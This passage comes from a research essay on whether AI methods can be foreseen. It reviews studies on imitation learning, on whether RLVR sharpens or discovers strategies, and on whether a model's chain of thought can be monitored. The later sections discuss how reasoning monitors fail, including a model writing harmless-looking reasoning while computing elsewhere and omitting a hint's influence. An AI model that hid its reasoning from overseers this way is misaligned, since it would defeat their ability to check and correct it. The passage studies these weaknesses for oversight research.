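These results are out of date as a measure of models, but they still bear on the question of method. The small models that won at prediction wrote less coherent prose than the people they beat. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, which sometimes takes very broad knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) mentions the models' greater general knowledge as a possible confounder, and notes that a model can win this game and still be poor at planning. So Yudkowsky was right that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. But a model can pass that level by knowing how often rare names occur, without using any strategy that a person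 would find strange.

### How imitators beat their teachers

If the ideal predictor reproduces the mixture of people it learned from, it seems unable to outperform the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple setting in which every expert contributes equally to the data on every problem. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

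The proof assumes that the software draws from the model's probabilities as they stand. In practice it often adjusts them first, using a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$Q_\tau(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_y Q(y)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures make the likeliest options even likelier, and near zero the model almost always picks the most probable one.

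Zhang's team trained small models on text records of games from the chess site Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None of them saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at three difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

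An invented example shows where the extra strength comes from. Three players face the same three positions, and each blunders once, in a different position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Best moves found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | best | best | blunder | 2 of 3 |
| Ben | best | blunder | best | 2 of 3 |
| Cal | blunder | best | best | 2 of 3 |
| Most common move | best | best | best | 3 of 3 |

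A model that has learned from all three gives the best move a probability of two-thirds in every position. At $\tau = 1$ it therefore finds two of the three on average, as they do. At $\tau = 0.5$ the formula squares the probabilities, to 4/9 and 1/9, and rescales them to 80 and 20 per cent, so the average rises to 2.4. Near zero the model finds all three. With a larger crowd, the model can find the best move even when most players miss it. If players find it 30 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly over ten blunders, each blunder gets 7 per cent, and a model with $\tau$ near zero always plays the best move.

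This works only if people make different mistakes. If 60 per cent of players make the same mistake, a model at near-zero temperature makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something like this held back the model capped at 1500. A player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, they found that higher-rated groups varied less in their moves, at least in common positions, where they could measure it.

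Predicting this model's moves is nearly the reverse of predicting Deep Blue's. Near zero temperature, the model plays the move it rates most likely for players like these, which is also the move an observer should predict. In the example with ten blunders, someone who names the best move is right about an individual player 30 per cent of the time and right about the model every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model both stronger and easier to predict. *Chessformer* (2026), which covers a newer model that imitates human play, puts the ceiling for predicting the moves of weak and intermediate players at around 50 per cent because those players are inconsistent. Low temperature removes much of that inconsistency.

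A model can therefore outplay its teachers using only moves they would readily expect. Zhang's team makes much the same point in its discussion, saying that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. The observer's job is harder in practice than in the table, because by about move 15 most positions are new and there is no vote to count. The model then has to generalise from similar positions, and the observer has to guess what the vote would have been.

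Writers also differ in what they know, which gives a model that imitates them two more ways to outperform any one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls the first skill selection. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers write most of the text about ciphers, a model that predicts text well will mostly answer legal questions like a lawyer and questions about ciphers like a cryptographer. In the second, skill generalisation, the model combines knowledge that no single writer had in full.

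To test the second, they invented facts about fictional people and places, divided them among simulated experts, trained a model on the experts' writing, and asked it questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. For example, one expert might know a person's employer and another that employer's birthplace. The model got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a baseline that used statistical shortcuts. It got over 60 per cent when it wrote out the connecting fact first.

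When a model combines different writers' knowledge, its output is harder to predict than when it follows their majority vote. A lawyer may be surprised when a model settles a contract question with a technique from cryptography, although a cryptographer would have thought of it at once. But the lawyer only lacks information, like the passenger who doesn't know the streets, and a panel with the right mix of specialists could supply it. A method unfamiliar to all the writers would have to come from what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery", which they leave outside their framework.

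### Where the examples run out

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that imitation gets harder past the most capable human authors because there are so few examples to extrapolate from. The number of people falls quickly as IQ rises. Tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so on a normal curve about one person in 30,000 scores above 160, one in 3.5 million above 175 and one in a billion above 190.

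IQ is a rough guide here, since some of the best text comes from many people working slowly. According to the post, a model might learn to write something like a scientific paper or a Wikipedia article in one pass, without editing. That would be superhuman mainly in speed. The stronger part of the argument concerns a request to write like someone cleverer than any known author. The training text doesn't contain that context, so the loss gives no guidance on how to continue from it. Even if a model has gained the ability to do better through prediction, its training hasn't linked that ability to such a request.

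Two theoretical papers try to define the limit precisely. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) holds that a model's knowledge is confined within a boundary fixed by its training data. How much this restricts a model depends on how close a new case must be to the data to count as inside the boundary. Zhang's chess models played reasonably in positions that had never occurred before, so the boundary must be wide enough to allow a good deal of novelty.

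*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the premise that discoveries are by definition missing from the training data. It estimates how much is missing with the Good–Turing statistic, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once. (If 4 per cent of the bird sightings in a survey are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 4 per cent.) On its account, discoveries lie on a fairly small frontier of plausible conjectures, but some hallucinations lie there too. An observer who sees a model go beyond its training data therefore can't expect it to succeed on that basis alone.

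The cleanest experiments withhold part of human knowledge from a model and test whether the model can recover it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed a series of such models a few Python functions and asked for new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models improved slowly with scale but stayed far behind otherwise identical models trained on the web. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The decoder goes beyond anything in the pre-1931 text, but anyone who had read the example would have expected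 it.

The test probably understates what imitation can do, because the models are small by current standards and many of the old texts are badly scanned. But some later knowledge leaked in, including the division of Germany, which would, if anything, make the results look better. Levine and colleagues also raise a harder question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, but they don't report trying this.

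Other models have also stayed close to their training data when tested outside it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that gave a grammatically flawless but incorrect explanation of Bitcoin, based on the ritual jade protocols of the Zhou dynasty. Someone who knew the model's sources could have foreseen both the style and the error. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a model trained only to imitate chess moves followed the rules even in positions very unlike its training data. It only partly adapted its strategy to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, though it played Chess960 nearly as well as ordinary chess against human opponents online.

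All these models learned mainly or entirely by imitation, so they are good for testing its effects but are poor substitutes for the systems people now use. In 2024, one reader of Yudkowsky's post already called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic" because developers had moved on to synthetic data and other kinds of training.

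## Whether reinforcement learning produces new methods

Of those other kinds of training, RLVR matters most for forecasting methods because it rewards only results. But since the first attempts all come from the base model, RLVR may do little more than sharpen, making solutions that the base model already produces more frequent. In that case, an observer could get a good preview of the trained model's methods by sampling the base model a few hundred times and keeping the attempts that pass the automatic check. The preview would miss any methods that RLVR adds and the base model almost never reaches.

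### What pass@k can show

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. Judged by a single attempt it looks incapable, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{256} \approx 0.92$$

If RLVR raises the model's success rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already sometimes solve the problem before training. Researchers therefore compare the base and trained models on pass@k with k in the hundreds or thousands. If the trained model's lead disappears as k grows, RLVR mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, whereas a lasting lead means the trained model may have found a new method.

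Sharpening has a simple ideal form. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write the goal of RLVR as the expected reward minus an optional penalty for moving away from the base model. With the penalty in place, the best possible trained model gives a response $y$ to a problem $x$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $q$ is the base model's probability, $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Say the base model solves a problem by algebra in 7 per cent of attempts, by drawing a diagram in 3 per cent, and fails in the rest. With $e^{\beta} = 81$, the trained model uses algebra 63 per cent of the time and the diagram 27 per cent, so it now succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, and the two methods are still in the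 ratio of 7 to 3. The outcome has become much easier to forecast without the method becoming any harder.

Real training can depart from this ideal in both directions. It works from a limited number of attempts, so it can lose the diagram altogether. But because the model uses the same weights for every problem, practice on one problem can also make a rare solution to another more likely.

Pass@k can also mislead because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. With enough attempts it would solve any problem, as would a program that picks tokens at random. The claim that a base model "could already" solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.

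Chance also inflates counts of problems gained and lost. If a model solves each of 1,000 problems once in 500 attempts on average, then with 256 attempts at each it will solve about 400 of them. A second run will also solve about 400, but not the same 400. About 240 problems will look newly gained and another 240 newly lost, even though the model hasn't changed.

Lucky answers are a bigger worry in mathematics, where usually only the final answer is checked automatically. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once. Models don't guess every number equally often, but a base model tends to give more varied answers than a trained one, so luck probably raises its score more.

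Pass@k counts the problems a model solves, so a model could switch to a completely different way of solving the same problems without changing its score.

### The case for sharpening

Most later work responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. It covers six mathematics benchmarks, with further comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

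The same pattern appears over the course of training. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH, in per cent:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
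| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on the new problems between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent. Some scored slightly higher than the base model, but none gained much.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were reaching right answers by luck. They read every chain of thought that led to a right answer on the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Of the 25 that the base model solved, 24 had at least one valid derivation, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also removed the AIME 2024 problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the base model still caught up with the trained model. On the hardest of these, five of the base model's six clear cases had a valid derivation. Luck explains some of the base model's successes, but apparently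 not most of them. The results were much the same in programming, where luck matters less because a program has to pass every test.

They then checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model also solved all but one of them.

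The paper has less evidence for its strongest claim, that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. It sampled 16 responses from the trained model to each of two AIME problems and measured how probable they were under the base model. The responses appeared similar to ones the base model was already likely to write. This supports using the base model to preview the trained model's reasoning, but two problems are too few to show that all of its reasoning paths were already there.

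Reinforcement learning did discover new strategies in Go, and Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger number of possible outputs in language. They argue that a language model can only explore by starting from sensible text, and that a response that differs greatly from the base model's typical output is usually nonsense and gets no reward. This is close to Simplicia's view that a model which stops imitating people also stops being useful. Distillation, where a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise scores at every k. In these experiments, models learned more new methods by imitation than by reinforcement.

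### New solutions after longer training

The main counterexample is ProRL, an Nvidia project that Mingjie Liu and colleagues described in 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, penalised it for drifting from a reference model, and periodically reset that reference so the trained model would keep exploring. They reported that it solved problems the starting model could not, mainly on tasks where the starting model was weak. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, summarises the result as a lasting expansion of what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and a plateau on others.

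Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote ProRL, later gave the models up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 problems that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is probably real. Some of the 48 gains may be luck.

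Results varied by task. On a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, an earlier ProRL model was right 96 per cent of the time on the first attempt and its starting model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts, so training had sharpened an ability the starting model already had. On another graph-colouring task and two other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached only 30 per cent and the starting model 40. The starting model was also ahead on AIME 2024, by 93.3 per cent to 83.3 after 8,192 attempts. That gap is only three problems, and lucky guesses could easily account for it because each answer is a number below 1,000.

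The clearest case of something new comes from an experiment designed to rule out prior knowledge. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They generated new puzzles and invented a programming syntax that no model could have seen in training. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If the puzzles are about equally hard, its success rate per attempt was probably below one in 4,000.

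Ordinary RLVR also failed, for a reason that is easy to see in GRPO, the algorithm most of these studies use. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training reinforces that attempt. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, its $A_i$ is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each successful attempt when half succeed. A rare method that works even once can therefore quickly become more common. But if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

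Sun and colleagues got around this with partial credit. They first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, after which the model very occasionally passed them all, and then switched to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all 100 test puzzles. Neither luck nor sharpening, in any useful sense of the word, can explain a change from 0 to 100 per cent.

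Later work helps explain why the two sides got such different results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on easy and hard mathematics problems. On an olympiad benchmark, pass@128 was 68.8 per cent before training, 69.9 after training on hard problems and 66.4 after training on easy ones. When they trained longer on hard problems, the overall score fell, but the model kept improving on problems that the starting model had never solved, so it was gaining new solutions while forgetting old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the same pattern under standard training, where a sizeable group of new solutions does not show in the total because the losses outnumber them.

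On this account, Yue's team saw mostly losses because the base models were already good at mathematics and had a lot to forget, while a model that starts near zero on an unfamiliar puzzle has little to forget. The explanation is plausible, and it means a flat or falling pass@256 is not evidence that training produced nothing new.

Training can improve a model much more with outside help. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), plain GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@256 on 90 AIME problems from 57.8 to 60.0 per cent, and training guided by a teacher raised it to 70.0. The larger gain comes partly from the teacher, as in distillation, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can discover by itself.

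### Borrowing 4 per cent of the words

A more direct test of what RLVR adds is to transfer parts of the trained model's behaviour to the base model and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained the chess models, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it they trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent.

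The first test used power sampling to check the simplest idea of sharpening, that RLVR only makes likely responses likelier. Power sampling works like a low temperature, but on whole responses instead of single tokens, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, it recovered 18 per cent of this model's improvement from RLVR. On AIME, it recovered no reliable improvement. The base model scored 9.6 per cent on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 10.0 per cent without it. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8 per cent with power sampling, barely more than when it always chose its most likely next token. The trained model scored about 23 per cent in both years.

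Part of this failure may come from the sampler leaving more responses unfinished or stuck in repetition. But power sampling would probably fail on hard problems anyway, because it favours responses that are probable under the base model, and on hard problems the most probable response is usually wrong. The result therefore counts against one mechanism of sharpening. RLVR favours correct responses, so it could still be raising the probability of correct solutions that the base model rarely writes.

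The next intervention worked much better. Zhang's team ran both models side by side and let the base model write each token unless the two models preferred different ones, in which case the program used the trained model's choice. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement.

| Who writes the response | pass@1 on the 120 problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
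| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, but taking its own preferred token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% |
| Base model, taking the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The trained model nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem...", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the improvement. Starting with a particular word is not a new method. It presumably makes the base model continue in the style of texts that start that way, which seem to be more careful. Most of the rest of the improvement came from later choices that simple rules could not reproduce. For example, inserting "Wait" at places where the trained model often wrote it cut the base model's score to 4.48 per cent, because the rule interrupted reasoning that was going well.

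A small share of the tokens can matter this much because every token becomes part of the text that the model continues from. In one successful response, the base model had added two counts to get 809. The trained model then supplied the token "Wait", and the base model went on to write that it had to make sure nothing had been counted twice. Responses with borrowed tokens were almost twice as long as the base model's own, at about 6,200 tokens against 3,200, although the base model still wrote 96 per cent of the tokens in them.

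So the 4 per cent figure doesn't show that the strategy stayed the same, or that each response contains 250 strategic decisions. Zhang's team sorted 9,099 replacements in responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Most of their examples of more consequential changes are pauses to check or restructure the work, which mathematics teachers commonly recommend.

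The results look closer to sharpening than to discovery, since the base model could carry out nearly everything once a few choices were made for it. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar inside the models. They could reproduce RLVR-trained models almost exactly by treating the effect of the weight changes as a linear adjustment to the starting model. The same method didn't work at all for models fine-tuned on written solutions. The RLVR-trained models seem to reuse what the base model had already learned to represent. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their experiment settles whether RLVR creates new reasoning paths.

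### More predictable openings

RLVR also makes some of a model's behaviour easier to forecast. Zhang and colleagues compared the first 300 characters of 16 responses to each problem and found that the base model averaged 15.6 distinct openings and the trained model 3.2. An observer who has seen a few of the trained model's responses to a problem can guess how the next one will start.

Shared openings make the responses only weakly predictable. The responses began in very few ways but still ended in an average of eight different answers, down from 9.4 for the base model. Knowing that a response will begin with "Alright" is almost no help in predicting whether it will use algebra or a diagram.

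Reinforcement learning also does not narrow every aspect of a model's behaviour. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, ProRL's final answers became more uniform while its individual word choices became less certain. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's responses become more alike mainly on problems used in its RLVR training, and stay varied on others. The effect is strong enough to reveal which problems were in the training data. The narrowing therefore helps an observer predict responses most on familiar problems and least on new ones, where a forecast would be more valuable.

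The pass@k results suggest that losing variety has a drawback, but RLVR's benefits may not depend on that loss. With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model in Zhang's experiment both solved about 61 per cent of the AIME problems, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5 per cent. The model with borrowed tokens kept more of its variety, with 9.7 distinct openings, and nearly matched the trained model's accuracy. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

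### What would count as a new method

These experiments counted solved problems, tokens and openings but didn't measure strategies directly, and a model can solve more problems without changing its strategy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how. Suppose a problem takes 60 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is $0.8^{60}$, or about one in 650,000, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RLVR raises its accuracy on each step to 98 per cent, the chance rises to 30 per cent. By the pass@k test, the trained model has gained a new solution, but it may have followed the same textbook plan as before and made fewer mistakes. In that case, an observer could have predicted its method correctly and been wrong only about whether it would succeed.

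Detecting a new method requires labeling the strategy used in each response. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, define a strategy as a broad procedure that can recur across problems. They built a set of tasks, such as sorting a list, finding a path through a grid and solving linear equations, where a program can identify the procedure from the solution. They also trained a model to separate its own strategies without seeing the labels. Their method concentrates on tokens that were hard for the base model to predict, since these tend to occur where the response takes up one strategy, which then shapes much of the remaining text.

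Nobody seems to have used such labels to settle the sharpening debate. To do so, researchers would label a large sample of solutions from a base model and from its trained version, then look for strategies that appear only in the trained version's solutions. To count as a new method, a strategy should recur on several problems and help the model succeed, because a rare label could be an accident. The labels would need a category for solutions that match no known procedure, or the program would assign a new method to an old class. The answer would also depend on how fine the labels are. "Dynamic programming" covers thousands of algorithms, so a trained model could invent one that would still get the same label.

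A strategy that is new to a model need not be new to people. Sun and colleagues consider the Manufactoria puzzles very different from ordinary programming, but people designed and played the game, and its logic resembles that of finite automata, simple machines that computer scientists have studied for decades. Someone who knew the game and finite automata could plausibly have said what a working program would look like. The model's method was new by any comparison with the base model, but it was much less surprising to a well-informed observer.

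They also tested how well learned skills carry over to new problems, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on combinations of skills they had learned separately, such as a rotating ball inside a rotating box. The models did worst on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat. RLVR helped least with these problems, where an observer would be most likely to fail to predict the method.

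### From small models to frontier systems

The trained models in these comparisons are all small by current standards. The largest in Yue's study has 32 billion parameters, Zhang's detailed experiments used 4 billion, and many of the training runs lasted a few hundred steps on problems with a single final answer. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, and suggested that models which act over many turns and learn from the responses might find newer solutions. Developers now train agents in roughly that way, so the sharpening result is weakest for these agents, where it would matter most.

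A larger base model could make RLVR either less or more likely to produce new methods. It can already solve more problems, which leaves RLVR less to add. One of the 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested gained only 8 problems and lost 23, out of nearly 3,000. But a more capable base model also occasionally solves much harder problems, and GRPO needs only an occasional success to start reinforcing an unusual method. The developer's choices about problems, partial credit and length of training probably matter more than size, since they made the difference between total failure and complete success on Manufactoria.

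The mechanisms should carry over to frontier systems better than the numbers. At any size, a model learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt earns the same reward, and a few early tokens can redirect a long response. The counts of problems gained and lost depend on the models and benchmarks tested, so they don't support a forecast for a frontier system. New mathematical proofs would be better evidence of methods that are new to people. Changes in how models word their reasoning affect whether anyone could spot such a method in time.

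Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for frontier systems. Many developers release only the model that has been through RLVR, without its base model or the problems it trained on, so only those developers can check whether the base model could already produce a surprising solution.

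## Whether readable reasoning makes methods foreseeable

A supervisor who cannot compare a frontier model with its base model may still be able to read the frontier model's chain of thought. If the model has to write out its reasoning, and does so in ordinary language, the supervisor might learn its strategy before it acts, no matter how unfamiliar the strategy is.

This would differ from the foresight Vinge and Yudkowsky had in mind. If Kasparov muttered his plans at the board, an amateur could announce Kasparov's next move without being any better at finding it, and would be in a Vingean position until he spoke. How much the muttering helps depends mostly on how early it comes. It also has to describe the plan accurately, in words the amateur understands.

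### Why long reasoning has to be written down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument that models have to write out long reasoning. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed, at this token or at earlier ones, but not what higher layers computed. The top layer's results reach the bottom layer only when the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next one. In a model with $L$ layers, a chain of reasoning can therefore contain at most about $L$ steps before it has to pass through written text.

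Suppose a model has 60 layers and can do one step per layer. If a calculation takes 6,000 steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the calculation has to pass through the text at least 99 times. Making the layers wider doesn't change this, because it only lets the model do more steps at once.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The architecture supports only the first claim, since nothing in it would stop a model from using words with meanings people wouldn't recognize. The second claim depends on training, because a model that learned from human text tends to use words the way people do.

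On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which later training could change. Even on hard tasks, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do the rest internally, and they do not settle whether the most serious harms require long reasoning at all.

This gap is significant for anyone trying to forecast methods, because choosing a strategy can take much less reasoning than carrying it out. A coding agent might choose the flat file in a single pass through its layers, because the problem resembles one from its training, and then write twenty pages about how to build it. The argument applies much better to those pages than to the choice of a flat file.

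### How far ahead a model plans

Readable reasoning can also appear too late to help predict the agent's method. If the agent writes in its first line that it will use a flat file, the engineer has almost the whole job to object. But if it tries the index, then the query, and turns to the flat file only in the last ten minutes, the engineer can follow every step and still expect the wrong method until nearly the end.

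Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked inside models for plans that had not yet appeared in the text. They trained small programs called probes on a model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes at each token, to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. If the model had made a detailed plan at the start, the probes should have been able to predict all three. They ran the tests on twelve kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning.

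In the Parity task, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. With one digit left to count, the probe scored 0.51 on both models (chance is 0.5). After the last digit, it scored 0.97 on the smaller model and 0.94 on the larger. In another task, the model has to determine whether two points lie on the same loop. The answer became detectable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

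The probes did better at the start of easier tasks, such as commonsense questions. But their early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning, so Xu and colleagues think the early signal is a vague impression rather than a plan. On the smaller model, the probes usually had the right token among their top five guesses for the next two positions, but were less accurate further ahead. They could reliably predict the length of the reasoning only when it could be inferred from the length of the question.

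These results suggest that the models mostly work a few steps at a time. This helps a supervisor who reads the reasoning as it is written, because there is probably no finished plan missing from the text. But it also means that the supervisor can't learn the whole method in advance from either the opening lines or the hidden states.

However, the probes tested for answers, wording and length, which are different from a method. In Parity, for example, it is easy to predict that the model will count the digits one by one. Only the answer is hard to predict, so the task is nearly the opposite of a Vingean one. Similarly, a model could be committed to proof by induction from its first token, before it has computed whether the proof will work. A probe for strategies might have found a longer planning horizon.

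The finished text does contain some information about the outcome. Xu and colleagues measured how uncertain Qwen3-32B was about each token and used the average to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average over the whole chain scored 0.72. Using only the 100 least certain tokens, out of more than 7,000 in a typical chain, raised this to 0.78. An observer can identify those tokens only after the model has written them.

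### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

A chain of thought can be clear and still have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$. Their measure of causal importance is

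$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts to reason, CIR is close to zero.

They also measured sufficiency, meaning whether the reasoning is complete enough to stand on its own. They removed the answer from the text and asked a second model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. This test is lenient because the second model can fill in missing steps.

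They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18, while sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures reliably improved only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations, and its answers depended on them. But on matrix puzzles, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague outline. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better.

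These results are compatible with the serial-reasoning argument, which doesn't cover tasks that a model can do without writing, so they raise more concern about easy tasks than hard ones. Reasoning that has no effect on the answer could still help an observer. If a model has already settled on algebra and then writes out the algebra, the reader still learns the method. Low sufficiency is worse for the reader because the text may not contain a recognisable method.

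Larger models also write a lot of reasoning that has no visible effect on the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions by restarting it from successively later points in its own reasoning. They found a passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points in only 42 per cent of chains. The other chains may have moved towards the answer in smaller steps, so this doesn't show that their reasoning was useless.

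Another approach measures monitorability, or how well a reader can detect some feature of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured it at intervals during 800 steps of RLVR on two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Most of their tests added a hint to a question and used a second model to detect the hint's influence from the reasoning. The score is the share of real cases that the second model caught, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly cleared. For example, catching 80 per cent and clearing 80 per cent gives 0.64.

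| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

RLVR therefore made the reasoning more informative at first, even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. This improvement later mostly stopped or reversed. It did not track gains in ability, and the two were sometimes negatively correlated. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the models giving less varied responses and attending more to the prompt. They don't think the answers came to depend more on the reasoning.

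Monitorability was also lower on harder problems, even though hard problems may force a model to write more down. This may be because using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can leave the hint out even when it has to write out a long derivation.

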